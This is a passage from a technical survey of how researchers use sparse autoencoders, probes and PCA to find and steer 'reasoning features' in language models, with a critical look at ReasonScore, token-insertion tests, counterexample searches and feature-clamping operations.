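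Ma and colleagues kept the 100 features with the highest d, in most cases out of 16,384. Their average d ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 in the main experiments, which is medium to large, but the two groups of texts still overlapped a good deal. In one model, a shortlisted feature was stronger on a random reasoning text than on a random other text about 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

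Ranking by that percentage instead of Cohen's d gave much the same shortlist. Changing the texts made a much bigger difference. For the same model and layer, the shortlists from the maths problems and the general questions had only 11 to 32 features in common. That is more than chance would produce, since two random lists of 100 would share fewer than one feature on average. But a general reasoning feature should be on both lists, and most features were on only one.

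Contrasting two sets of texts isolates a skill only if the sets differ mainly in that skill. Maths problems and web pages also differ in subject, vocabulary and layout, so a feature for equations would rank highly. Recording only each feature's highest strength also means that a feature active on a single "therefore" can score as well as one active throughout a derivation. Comparing step-by-step answers with direct answers to the same questions would remove the difference in subject, but the step-by-step answers would still contain more words like "therefore".

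### Features active around words of doubt

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from words like "wait" and "maybe", which appear much more often in the output of reasoning models than in ordinary worked solutions. They hypothesised that these words mark the moments when the model is reasoning. They studied a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They trained an L1 SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19, using a billion tokens split evenly between chats and reasoning texts.

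To choose the words, they compared R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems. They took the words whose frequency rose most, dropped those that are common in books, and picked ten that suggested doubt, reflection or exploring alternatives. They then gave every feature a ReasonScore:

ReasonScore = (share of activity near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average strength divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. H measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words, from 0 (all near one word) to 1 (equal near all ten).

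Suppose a feature accounts for 0.4% of all activity near the words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it is equally active near all ten words, H is 1 and the score is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If it is equally active near two of them and silent near the other eight, H is log 2/log 10, or about 0.30. Raising this to the power 0.7 gives 0.43, so the score falls to 0.43 × 0.4 − 0.1, or about 0.07. If it is active near only one word, H is 0 and the score is −0.1. A feature that detects only "wait" would therefore miss the shortlist, though one that detects hesitant words in general could score highly.

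Galichin and colleagues kept the 200 features with the highest scores and read examples of the texts that activated them. They judged 46 to be good candidates because each matched a clear concept, was active on varied problems and promoted words connected with reasoning. They sorted these 46 into three categories, which were uncertainty, exploration and reflection.

The researchers then steered the model with each of the 46 features, adding the feature's decoder direction at twice its highest observed strength. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, 9 features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to 2 points, and 8 lowered it by up to 4 points. The researchers tested the best nine, and one that shortened the reasoning, on the AIME 2024 maths competition and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For four of these features, the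 table shows the accuracy of a majority vote over four answers, with the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens in brackets.

| Feature turned up | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
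| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The paper's summary reports gains of 2.2% in accuracy and 20.5% in length. Both figures are for MATH-500, but they come from different features. Feature 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 points and made the reasoning about 5% longer, while feature 16778 raised accuracy by 0.8 points and made the reasoning 20.5% longer. Feature 61104 had the largest gain on AIME and shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the better scores.

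The gains are also less certain than they look. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so feature 61104's gain of 13.4 points is four more correct answers. On MATH-500, some of the improvement is probably luck, because the researchers used the same benchmark to pick the nine best features. The gains of 1 to 4 points on GPQA don't have that problem, but they are small.

In one example, the model had to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. Without steering it wrote about 1,500 tokens of reasoning. With steering it wrote about 2,000, checked its work by different methods, and gave the same answer.

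Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in a model without reasoning training. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, using ordinary text. Then they continued training the SAE on reasoning texts, on the reasoning model's activations, or on both. They counted a feature as present if one of the SAE's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. They found none of the 46 in the base model or after changing only the model. They found 4% after changing only the text, and 60% or 51% after changing both, depending on which they changed first.

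They conclude that most of these features emerge only with reasoning training. The text was the same in both cases, so the jump from 4% to 60% suggests that the training changed something. But a missing match is weak evidence that the base model lacks a direction. Paulo and Belrose found that a new random seed alone can leave most of an SAE's features unmatched, and here 40% of the 46 features failed to reappear even with the right model and the right texts.

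A bigger limitation is the assumption that reasoning happens near the ten words. A feature that helps carry the 1 in 38 + 47 would get a poor ReasonScore, because people rarely write "maybe" there. The method is better suited to finding features for hesitation and changes of approach.

### Reading a feature's output words

Researchers can also translate a decoder direction into words without running the model on any text. The model gets its next-token scores by multiplying the final vector by the unembedding matrix U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Applying the same matrix to a feature's decoder direction d gives the feature's direct effect on those scores:

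change in scores = Uᵀd

As a toy example, let d be (0.6, 0.8) and let the columns for "wait", "so" and "banana" be (1, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0.5). At strength 1, the feature adds 1.4 to the score for "wait", adds 0.6 to "so" and subtracts 0.2 from "banana". At strength 5, these changes become 7, 3 and −1. The order stays the same, so one list of words describes the feature at every strength. This method is called the logit lens because the scores are called logits. According to Ma and colleagues, Fang and colleagues used it to pick features that strongly promote reasoning words.

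The list covers only what the feature does if later layers ignore it. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, work out what this leaves out. For a small change to the residual stream, each later attention or MLP block passes the change on as it is (the identity matrix I) and adds a response of its own (a matrix J). For one later layer, this gives

(I + J_MLP)(I + J_att) = I + J_att + J_MLP + J_MLP J_att

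The four terms correspond to four routes to the output: straight through, through attention, through the MLP, and through both. The logit lens keeps only I, the straight-through route. With ten layers remaining, that is one route out of more than a million, which helps explain why the lens gives a list of apparently unrelated words for many features, especially in earlier layers.

Query Lens includes the other routes by putting the full product between Uᵀ and d. It also applies the reverse calculation to the encoder to find which changes to the input tokens would make the feature more active. Researchers can then check whether the words that activate a feature match the words it promotes. However, the calculation assumes small changes around a particular text, and steering often makes large changes.

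*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages a similar matrix over 1,000 prompts and over later positions in the text. The result shows which words an activation tends to lead to, including words that might come later. When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the words they read from its activations included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readings were still noisy in roughly the first third of the model. The method could also be applied to decoder directions.

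All of these readouts can be uninformative for skill features. A feature that makes the model write "wait" gives a clear list of promoted words, but one that helps with addition may promote no particular word, since the correct digit depends on the problem.

### Task features from worked examples

Shortlisting is easier when researchers know exactly which operation the model should perform. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model will usually continue with "slow", because it has picked up the task from the examples. This is called in-context learning. Earlier work showed that averaging the activations at the arrows over many antonym prompts gives a "task vector". Adding that vector to the model's activations on the prompt "fast →" can make it answer "slow" without any examples.

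Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, broke such vectors down into SAE features, mainly in Google's Gemma 1 2B. Putting a task vector through the encoder gave more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant. An average over many activations is unlike the single activations in an SAE's training data. The researchers therefore treated the feature strengths θ as adjustable and tuned them to minimise

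L(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁

Here L(θ) is the model's prediction loss on prompts without examples, while the weighted sum of decoder directions steers it. The other term penalises the total strength of the features. This removed about 70% of the active features and kept the vector's effect. A feature survives only if it helps the model do the task, so the method already includes a test of cause and effect, which contrast and ReasonScore do not. (Researchers can also rank reasoning features by what steering with them does.)

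Some of the surviving features are active just before the model completes the task. The antonym feature, for example, is active on "and" in "hot and cold". Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. In example prompts such as "hot → cold", about 90% of their activity was on the arrows. They also found task-detection features, which are active on the answer in each example, such as "cold". For most tasks, ablating the detection feature made the matching execution feature much less active. Detecting the task in the examples therefore seems to help activate the execution feature at the next arrow.

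Steering with one execution feature usually helped with one task and did little for unrelated ones, which is the specificity a switch needs. Related tasks were an exception, since translation tasks shared a general feature and needed another one to specify the language. The researchers measured how much steering reduced prediction loss, which can fall even if the model's top prediction is still wrong.

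"Execution" may also be too strong a word. The feature could simply signal that an antonym is needed, leaving later layers to produce "slow", which would make it closer to a mode than to a procedure. The tasks are also very simple, with short answers and an arrow marking where each answer begins, whereas a chain of thought can contain dozens of different operations with no such marker.

### Skill axes without an SAE

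*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* uses principal component analysis (PCA) instead of an SAE. For each of 50,000 worked maths solutions, the researchers joined the activations from all layers into one long vector and averaged it over the tokens. PCA finds the direction along which these vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. GPT-5 labelled both ends of each direction by comparing the most extreme solutions.

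In Llama 3 8B, the main axis runs from symbolic calculus to conceptual reasoning about discrete objects such as graphs. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, the axis with symbolic calculus at one end has proofs about combinatorial strategies at the other. Other axes run from short arithmetic answers to long rigorous proofs, or from basic algebra with direct solutions to long, advanced, exploratory work. Several of these axes mix subject, difficulty and length. An SAE might separate these properties, and the paper suggests SAEs as a next step.

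The researchers first used the axes to choose training data. They ran small trials, each with 1,000 solutions from one end of an axis, and the results predicted those of full training fairly well (a correlation of 0.73 over 20 ends). They then trained on solutions from the most promising end. With 10,000 examples, Qwen scored 60.8% on MATH-500, compared with 50.0% for randomly chosen examples and 59.0% for examples written to target human-defined skills. On harder competition problems, it scored 28% with the chosen examples, 20% with random ones and 25% with the skill-targeted ones. On easy grade-school problems, the chosen examples did slightly worse than random ones. With 1,000 examples, Llama scored 34.5% on MATH-500, compared with 30.6% for random ones.

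Grouping the solutions by text embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) gave no comparable benefit, so the activations contained useful information that the embeddings lacked. But finding good training data for a skill doesn't show that a feature can switch the skill on or off, and the steering results are harder to interpret.

Steering Llama towards the calculus end raised the share of MATH-500 problems it solved at least once in eight attempts from 71.0% to 75.8%. Steering towards the opposite end also raised it, to 74.2% at best. If the axis were a switch for one useful skill, the two directions should have had opposite effects. Steering towards calculus did lower the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, while steering the other way raised it. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 41.4% to 43.1% with steering towards calculus and hardly changed with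 steering the other way. At the highest steering strength, it fell below 41.4% in both directions.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

The PCA axes are given names after they are computed, whereas *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang and Lei, 2026) starts with three named skills. Deduction draws a conclusion that must follow from the premises, induction finds a general rule from particular cases, and abduction picks the most plausible explanation. For each skill, the researchers gave the model problems with a strong prompt, meant to help it reason, and with a weak one. They kept the problems that the model solved with the strong prompt but not with the weak one, averaged the activations over each answer, and trained a linear probe to tell successes from failures. They used the probe's direction as the vector for that skill.

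This contrast isolates the skill better than comparing maths problems with web pages does, because both answers are attempts at the same problem. But the prompts also differ, so the vector may partly capture the instructions in the strong prompt.

Steering Llama 3.1 8B with these vectors raised accuracy from 49.0% to 55.2% on deduction and from 32.3% to 39.2% on abduction. For induction, a score based on overlap with a reference answer rose from 26.4 to 27.1. These results come from taking the model's most likely token at every step. When the researchers sampled five answers and averaged the results, the gain fell to 2.5 points on deduction and 0.1 on abduction.

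The three vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another, and Wang and Lei take this to mean that the model represents the three types of reasoning separately. But almost any two unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and these three came from datasets with different formats. All three also raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems by similar amounts, from 76.3% to between 77.8% and 78.3%, so at least part of their effect seems to be general.

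Wang and Lei then used an SAE to improve the vectors. For each feature, they divided its average squared strength in successful answers by its average squared strength in failed ones. They kept roughly the top tenth by this ratio and, from those, chose the features that were most active overall, because a feature with averages of 0.04 and 0.01 has the same ratio as one with 4 and 1. They then retrained the three vectors to be more alike, penalizing each vector for moving away from its own SAE features. Accuracy rose further, to 56.5% on deduction and 41.0% on abduction.

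The deduction vector made words like "therefore" and "since" more likely, and the abduction vector did the same for phrases like "more plausible". These words fit the labels well, but we would also expect them if the vectors mainly changed the answer's style.

### What a shortlist establishes

Features are usually shortlisted because they tend to occur with a skill in a particular set of texts. Agreement between several methods can make this association look stronger than it is. A feature that detects hesitant words could have a high Cohen's d, a high ReasonScore and a convincing list of output words, because all three can depend on the same vocabulary.

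To tell such a detector from a feature for reflection, researchers have to change either the text or the feature. For example, they can insert "wait" into a recipe and check whether the feature becomes active, or they can change the feature and check whether the model reasons differently.

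## Testing what a candidate feature responds to

Ma and colleagues tested whether the features on their shortlists respond to reasoning or to the words that usually accompany it. They used 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer, a set of reasoning texts and a ranking method. The 14 main configurations cover seven layers, each tested with maths problems and with general questions. Three of the layers are from Gemma 3 4B, three are from Gemma 3 12B, and one is from the Llama 8B model that DeepSeek trained to reason. For the Llama model, they used the SAE from Galichin and colleagues, but ranked its features by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore. The other eight configurations add three models and two more ranking methods.

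### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it stays inactive on ordinary text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
- **Semantic invariance:** it responds about equally when someone rewrites a piece of reasoning in other words without changing the logic.

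For example, a backtracking feature should be active on "The key doesn't fit, so I'll go back and try the other door", which contains no typical word of doubt. It should be inactive on "Wait here for the bus". Ranking by Cohen's d selects for specificity, but checking the other criteria requires new texts.

### Inserting a feature's top words into ordinary text

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues listed the single tokens and the sequences of two and three tokens on which it was strongest in the reasoning texts. They then inserted a few of these into 500 pieces of ordinary text in eight different ways, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering them through the text. They compared the feature's highest strength in the edited pieces with that in unedited ones.

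They classified each feature by its largest effect across the eight methods, using the usual cut-offs for Cohen's d. They called features with a large effect token-driven, those with a medium effect partially token-driven, and those with a small effect weakly token-driven. Features below the cut-off for a small effect were labelled "context-dependent", because the words alone barely changed their activity.

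The inserted words had at least a small effect on 45% to 90% of the candidates in the main configurations, and on 43% to 96% across all 22 configurations. Of the 1,400 candidates in the main experiments, 44% showed a large effect, 12% a medium one, 18% a small one and 26% a negligible one. The table shows how much this varied between models for the shortlists from maths problems.

| Model and layer | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
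|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

In Gemma 3 4B, three words are often enough to activate a supposed reasoning feature. In Gemma 2 2B, such words mostly have small or negligible effects, so it would be an overstatement to call that model's candidates word detectors.

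Cohen's d also doesn't show whether the inserted words activate a feature as strongly as real reasoning does. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the candidates' median strength was 26 on ordinary text, 69 after the insertion and 144 on reasoning text, so the words closed only about a third of the gap. The gap nearly closes if averages are used instead (417, 550 and 558), but a few very strong features can dominate an average.

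The test also lacks a control with random words. Three out-of-place tokens at the start of a web page make the text odd, and some features may respond to that oddness. A comparison with three unrelated tokens would have shown how much of the effect depends on these particular words.

### Searching for counterexamples

Inserted words had a negligible effect on 364 candidate features in the main experiments. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each configuration, 248 in total, and used Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples.

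Gemini received the feature's top tokens, some reasoning texts that strongly activated the feature, and the feature's strength on each token of those texts. It then proposed a pattern the feature might detect, such as a certain way of announcing a plan. Next it wrote five texts that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the feature's top reasoning texts, meant to keep the content but change the wording.

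The researchers ran the original model on these texts and measured the feature's strength. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature reached more than half of its highest strength on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the feature stayed below 5% of that strength. For example, if the highest strength was 600, a text about cooking would be a false positive above 300, and a paraphrase would be a false negative below 30. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and stopped early once it had three of each kind. It then judged whether the feature was genuine.

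Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also rejected all 117 features tested in Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models.

Some of the counterexamples are convincing. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, feature 4010 was active on the "I" in "First, I need to" at the start of worked arithmetic problems. It was about equally active on a text that began the same way but described wiping crumbs off a table. It was barely active on a correct, paraphrased solution to a problem about sharing 9 cookies among 3 friends.

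Feature 1148, from the same layer, looked like a feature for breaking a problem into parts. One of its top texts included a plan to "break down the training process into key components". But it was also active on a description of a corporate safety manual that used words like "categorizes" and "break down", and it was barely active on a paraphrase of the plan in simpler words, "split the big task into smaller bits". Another feature, 13118, responded to words like "separately" and "individually", including in instructions for packing china.

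Other counterexamples are weaker. For feature 491, one original text contained a plan for an answer about the ethics of AI, starting with the data used to train models. The paraphrase stated that the risks are greatest when developers collect data. It kept the subject but lost the planning, so a real planning feature should not have activated on it either. In one of the texts "without reasoning" for feature 14872, a narrator checks a car's tyres by looking up the recommended pressure and working out which tyre looks low. Many people would call that reasoning. Gemini wrote these texts and also judged the features, so any mistake about what counts as reasoning could affect both steps.

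The search also favours finding failures. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of all fair paraphrases. In ten rounds of five paraphrases, Gemini would have about an 89% chance of finding at least three that fail to activate it. But of the 153 features for which the paper gives the number of rounds, 115 took at most two. Those 115 features were inactive on at least three of no more than ten paraphrases, a poor result for features that are supposed to track meaning.

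Features for simpler concepts can also miss texts that should activate them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model imitate the texts that activate a feature, and measured how often the imitations activated it too. In a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 82 of the 1,347 features with the clearest meanings were active on at most half of the imitations. When people checked a sample of the texts that features had missed, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the feature.

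So other features also fail to activate on similar texts, but only about 6% of the clear features did so this often. The comparison is rough because Tian and colleagues let the imitations reuse typical wording, while Gemini's texts were written to avoid it.

### Why sparsity could favour words over reasoning

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why an SAE might keep a word cue and lose the reasoning that comes with it. They model the activation for a piece of reasoning as

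*h* = *a* *v*₁ + *b* *g*

Here *v*₁ is the direction of a cue that all the reasoning texts share, such as the word "wait", and *a* is its strength. The vector *g* represents everything that differs between them. It is random and spreads evenly over *n* directions that are at right angles to one another and to *v*₁. Its squared length averages 1, so the varying part *b* *g* has an average squared length, or energy, of *b*².

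The dictionary in this model is ideal, with one feature for each of the *n* + 1 directions. An L1 SAE with sparsity weight λ then subtracts λ/2 from the size of every component and sets components smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue is a single large component, so it loses λ/2 only once. The varying part consists of *n* small components, typically of size *b*/√*n*, and each of them either loses λ/2 or is set to zero.

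The theorem puts an upper limit on how much of the varying part the SAE recovers on average:

recovered energy ≤ *b*² × 2φ(*u*)/*u*, where *u* = λ√*n*/(2*b*)

The number *u* is the threshold divided by the typical size of a component, and φ(*u*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *u*. The proof calculates how much energy one random component keeps after the subtraction, multiplies this by *n*, and applies a standard bound on the tail of the bell curve.

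If λ/*b* = 0.4, the threshold is 0.2*b*. With 25 dimensions, a typical component is *b*/5 = 0.2*b*, the same size as the threshold, so *u* = 1, φ(1) ≈ 0.242, and the SAE recovers at most about 48% of *b*². With 225 dimensions, a typical component is only *b*/15 ≈ 0.067*b*, so *u* = 3, φ(3) ≈ 0.0044, and the limit falls to about 0.3%. The exact formula in the proof gives even lower recoveries, about 15% and 0.04%. A cue of strength *a* = *b* keeps 80% of its strength, or 64% of its energy, in both cases.

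TopK SAEs have a similar problem. A large cue easily ranks in the top K, but K active features can recover at most a fraction (K/*n*)(2 ln(2*n*) + 2) of the varying part, where *n* is the number of dimensions. With K = 10 and *n* = 2,000, that is about 9%.

These results depend on the variation being spread evenly. Real reasoning steps probably come in recurring kinds, such as checking a sum or trying a special case, and an SAE with thousands of features could learn one for each kind. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simplified and use it to motivate the experiments.

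Mathematically, *v*₁ doesn't have to stand for a word, either. If every reasoning text shared a direction for the reasoning mode, the SAE would keep that direction in the same way. So the theorem gives a reason to expect an SAE to lose the changing details of a reasoning procedure, but it doesn't show that the SAE keeps only vocabulary.

### What the strict criteria leave open

A feature could fail these criteria and still be related to reasoning. It might respond both to a phrase and to the process that the phrase usually introduces. Several features might also represent a skill together, with none of them tracking it alone. Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule out either possibility.

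Their results also cover only the 100 shortlisted features in each configuration. A feature for carrying digits would be active on few of the reasoning texts, so it might never reach the shortlist. The failure of all 248 features is therefore stronger evidence against this way of choosing candidates than against SAEs in general. (He and colleagues report a control with pseudo-reasoning text that points the other way for their own features.)

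Even the clearest counterexamples fit more than one explanation. Feature 4010 might detect only the phrase "First, I need to". Or it might represent the model's prediction that a list of steps will follow, which would be reasonable after those words even when the task is wiping a table. In that case, the feature could help start step-by-step text but would play no part in the arithmetic.

### Separating the words from the meaning

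Part of the problem may be that SAEs are trained on single tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, start from the finding that a feature may detect the word "wait" instead of backtracking. They trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and compared them with two SAEs trained on single tokens. All the SAEs used the same layer of Qwen3.5 9B and the same amount of text.

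The researchers chose one feature from each SAE for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. They had a language model write 100 test passages for each kind, and then two new versions of each passage, one that kept the reasoning without its typical words and one that kept such words without the reasoning. They set each feature's cutoff so that at most 5% of ordinary texts would count as reasoning.

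The feature from an SAE trained to reconstruct passage averages detected 66% of backtracking passages that lacked the typical words, while the features from the two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. This suggests that an SAE feature can track backtracking without the usual vocabulary, which is the kind of invariance Ma and colleagues were looking for.

However, the test was harder for the token-level SAEs. The rewrites removed the words that most strongly activated these SAEs' features, and the texts without reasoning were written to include such words. Wang and colleagues did not choose words this way for the passage-level SAEs. They defend the choice on practical grounds, arguing that someone searching for reasoning would want to find passages that lack the obvious words.

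The combined results for all five kinds of reasoning are also less dramatic. The score is the average of the share of reasoning passages without typical words that a feature detects and the share of passages without reasoning that it correctly rejects. A feature that was never active would score 50%, because it would miss all the reasoning passages and reject all the others. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%. A passage-level SAE that also learned to predict the neighbouring passage scored between 59% and 64% in three settings, which is above 50% but far from reliable.

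*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) separates words from meaning without an SAE. The researchers trained probes to find a direction for each of several reasoning operations, then compared occurrences of the same word in passages that used different operations. In early layers these occurrences were mostly mixed together, but from the middle layers onwards they gradually separated along the probe directions. Since the word was the same, the difference must have come from its context. Blocking attention to the earlier text weakened the signal for the operation.

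The model's activations therefore contain information about the current operation that isn't in the current word. That is compatible with the theorem, because a probe can find a direction that a sparse dictionary fails to isolate. But the information could come from other words in the context. The activation for "the" could differ after "wait, that's wrong" only because attention has copied information about "wait" into it. Combining this method with rewritten passages would be a stricter test.

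The link between reasoning features and certain words also seems to extend beyond the Gemma and Llama models. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that the words that appear when reasoning-related SAE features are strongly active overlap substantially across model families.

### Word-triggered features can still change behaviour

Ma and colleagues' two main tests measure when a feature is active, not what happens when someone adds its decoder direction. Adding the direction of a feature that is active only on "wait" could still make a model reconsider its answer, perhaps just by making it write "wait" and continue from there.

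Ma and colleagues ran a small steering experiment on layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B. They took the three features with the highest Cohen's d on maths problems and added each one's decoder direction at twice its highest observed strength.

| Feature turned up | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

None of the features helped. Steering with feature 1053 lowered the model's GPQA score by 24 points, to 13.6%, although the paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal. Guessing would score about 25% on these four-option questions, so a score this low suggests that many responses contained no usable answer, perhaps because the steering had made the text incoherent. The researchers tried no lower strength, so we can't tell from this experiment whether weaker steering would have helped.

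Other researchers have had more success with features chosen partly for their connection with certain words. Some of the features that Galichin and colleagues found through words like "maybe" improved accuracy on maths problems. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), Fang and colleagues kept only features that promote words associated with a particular reasoning strategy, which removed more than 99% of the dictionary. They then ranked the remaining features by how well steering with them controlled the strategy. Using the best features to redirect a model from a wrong approach raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

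Ma and colleagues argue that such gains don't show that a feature represents reasoning, because simple changes to a model's wording can also improve benchmark scores. This is a fair objection to calling it a reasoning feature, but it matters less to someone who only wants a working switch. Fang and colleagues may have found features that work better as switches partly because they ranked features by the effect of steering, which Cohen's d doesn't measure.

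## Building a steering vector and applying it

Steering can mean any of several operations, which can give different results with the same feature. Researchers also have to choose a layer, a set of tokens and a strength. There are simpler ways to get a steering vector than taking it from an SAE.

### Adding, clamping and removing

In the formulas below, *x* is the original activation, *x′* is the activation after the intervention, *d* is the feature's decoder direction scaled to length 1, and *z* is the feature's strength as computed by the encoder.

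The simplest operation adds the direction:

*x′* = *x* + *αd*

The number *α* is the steering strength. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, finds a feature by comparing positive and negative examples and then applies this operation. The operation adds the same amount whether or not the feature is already active, and it uses the SAE only to get *d*.

Clamping sets the feature's strength to a chosen value *c*. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, run the encoder, replace the feature's strength with *c* and decode the result. They then add back the reconstruction error. The contributions of all the other features cancel, which leaves

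*x′* = *x* + (*c* − *z*)*d*

Clamping a feature to 10 adds 7*d* if its strength is 3, but subtracts 2*d* if its strength is 12. So clamping can weaken a feature that is already very active, while adding *αd* with a positive *α* always moves the activations in the direction of *d*.

Clamping to zero subtracts the feature's contribution:

*x′* = *x* − *zd*

This is the usual way to ablate an SAE feature. It does nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive.

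Projecting out a direction removes everything that lies along it:

*x′* = *x* − (*x*·*d*)*d*

Without using the encoder, the operation removes whatever the activation contains along *d*, including contributions from other features whose directions overlap with *d*.

To change several features at once, a researcher can decode the old and the new list of strengths and add only the difference to the original activation:

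*x′* = *x* + W_dec(**z′** − **z**)

Here **z** is the full list of strengths before the change and **z′** is the list after it. The decoder's fixed vector and the reconstruction error both cancel. Some researchers use the whole new reconstruction instead, which puts the error into the model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov do this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) when they turn a feature up.

Another option is to multiply a feature's strength. This can strengthen a behaviour whose feature is already active, but it can't start one whose feature is inactive, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the chosen features, adds back the reconstruction error, and averages the results over many texts to get a fixed steering vector.

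### The same feature, different results

The two-dimensional dictionary from the discussion of SAE training shows how much these operations can differ. Its directions are d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose again that d1 stands for doing arithmetic and d3 for checking arithmetic, and that the model is doing arithmetic without checking it, so x = (2, 0).

The readings are 2 for d1, 0 for d2 and 1.2 for d3. A top-one SAE keeps only the largest reading, so it sets d1 to 2 and the other two features to zero, and it rebuilds x exactly. The table shows the results of trying to change d3.

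| Operation | New activation | Reading along d1 | Reading along d3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Add 2·d3 | (3.2, 1.6) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Clamp the d3 feature to 2 | (3.2, 1.6) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Subtract the d3 feature's contribution | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Project out d3 | (1.28, −0.96) | 1.28 | 0 |

Adding 2·d3 is meant to turn on checking, but it also raises the arithmetic reading from 2 to 3.2 because the directions overlap. If the model then solves more problems, the extra arithmetic signal could be the reason.

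Projecting out d3 has the opposite side effect, lowering the arithmetic reading by 36% even though x contained no checking to remove. It also makes the activation's second component −0.96, which no combination of these features could produce because feature strengths can't be negative.

Subtracting the feature's contribution changes nothing, because d3 was never active. One researcher could therefore correctly report that ablating the checking feature had no effect, while another correctly reported that removing the checking direction damaged the model's arithmetic. Neither result would show whether the model needs to check its work.

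The operations differ less when the feature is active. With x = (1.2, 1.6), the SAE sets d3 to 2, and both subtraction and projection give (0, 0). Clamping d3 to 2 changes nothing, while adding 2·d3 doubles the activation.

A third activation shows why the SAE's reconstruction error matters. With x = (2, 0.5), the SAE still keeps only d1, so it rebuilds (2, 0) and loses the 0.5. If a researcher clamps d3 to 2 and passes on the new reconstruction, the model receives (3.2, 1.6). Adding only the difference between the two reconstructions to x gives (3.2, 2.1), which preserves the 0.5.

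### Layer, tokens and strength

A change at an early layer passes through many later layers, which can transform or cancel it. A change near the end mostly affects the choice of the next word. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of the layers, features mostly detected particular input words and did little to promote those words in the output. In the last third, features promoted particular output words but were no longer closely tied to the words that activated them. Features in the layers between these two groups did neither very clearly.

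Adjusting one feature in the right layer can be enough to steer a simple behaviour. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which adjusting a single SAE feature in the middle-to-late layers changed the language of a model's output with up to 90% success.

Researchers also differ in which tokens they steer. Jørgensen and Hansen change every token, including the marker that opens the text. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) steers only while the model generates its answer. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) changes only the last token of the prompt.

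The choice of which tokens to steer matters for telling a reasoning mode from a reasoning procedure. Steering every token could change how the model reads the problem as well as how it solves it. If steering once at the end of the prompt leads to hundreds of tokens of reasoning, the feature probably affects whether the model starts reasoning, and the model does the rest by itself. If the reasoning stops whenever the steering stops, the feature may be needed throughout, though it could also just be forcing a style on each new token.

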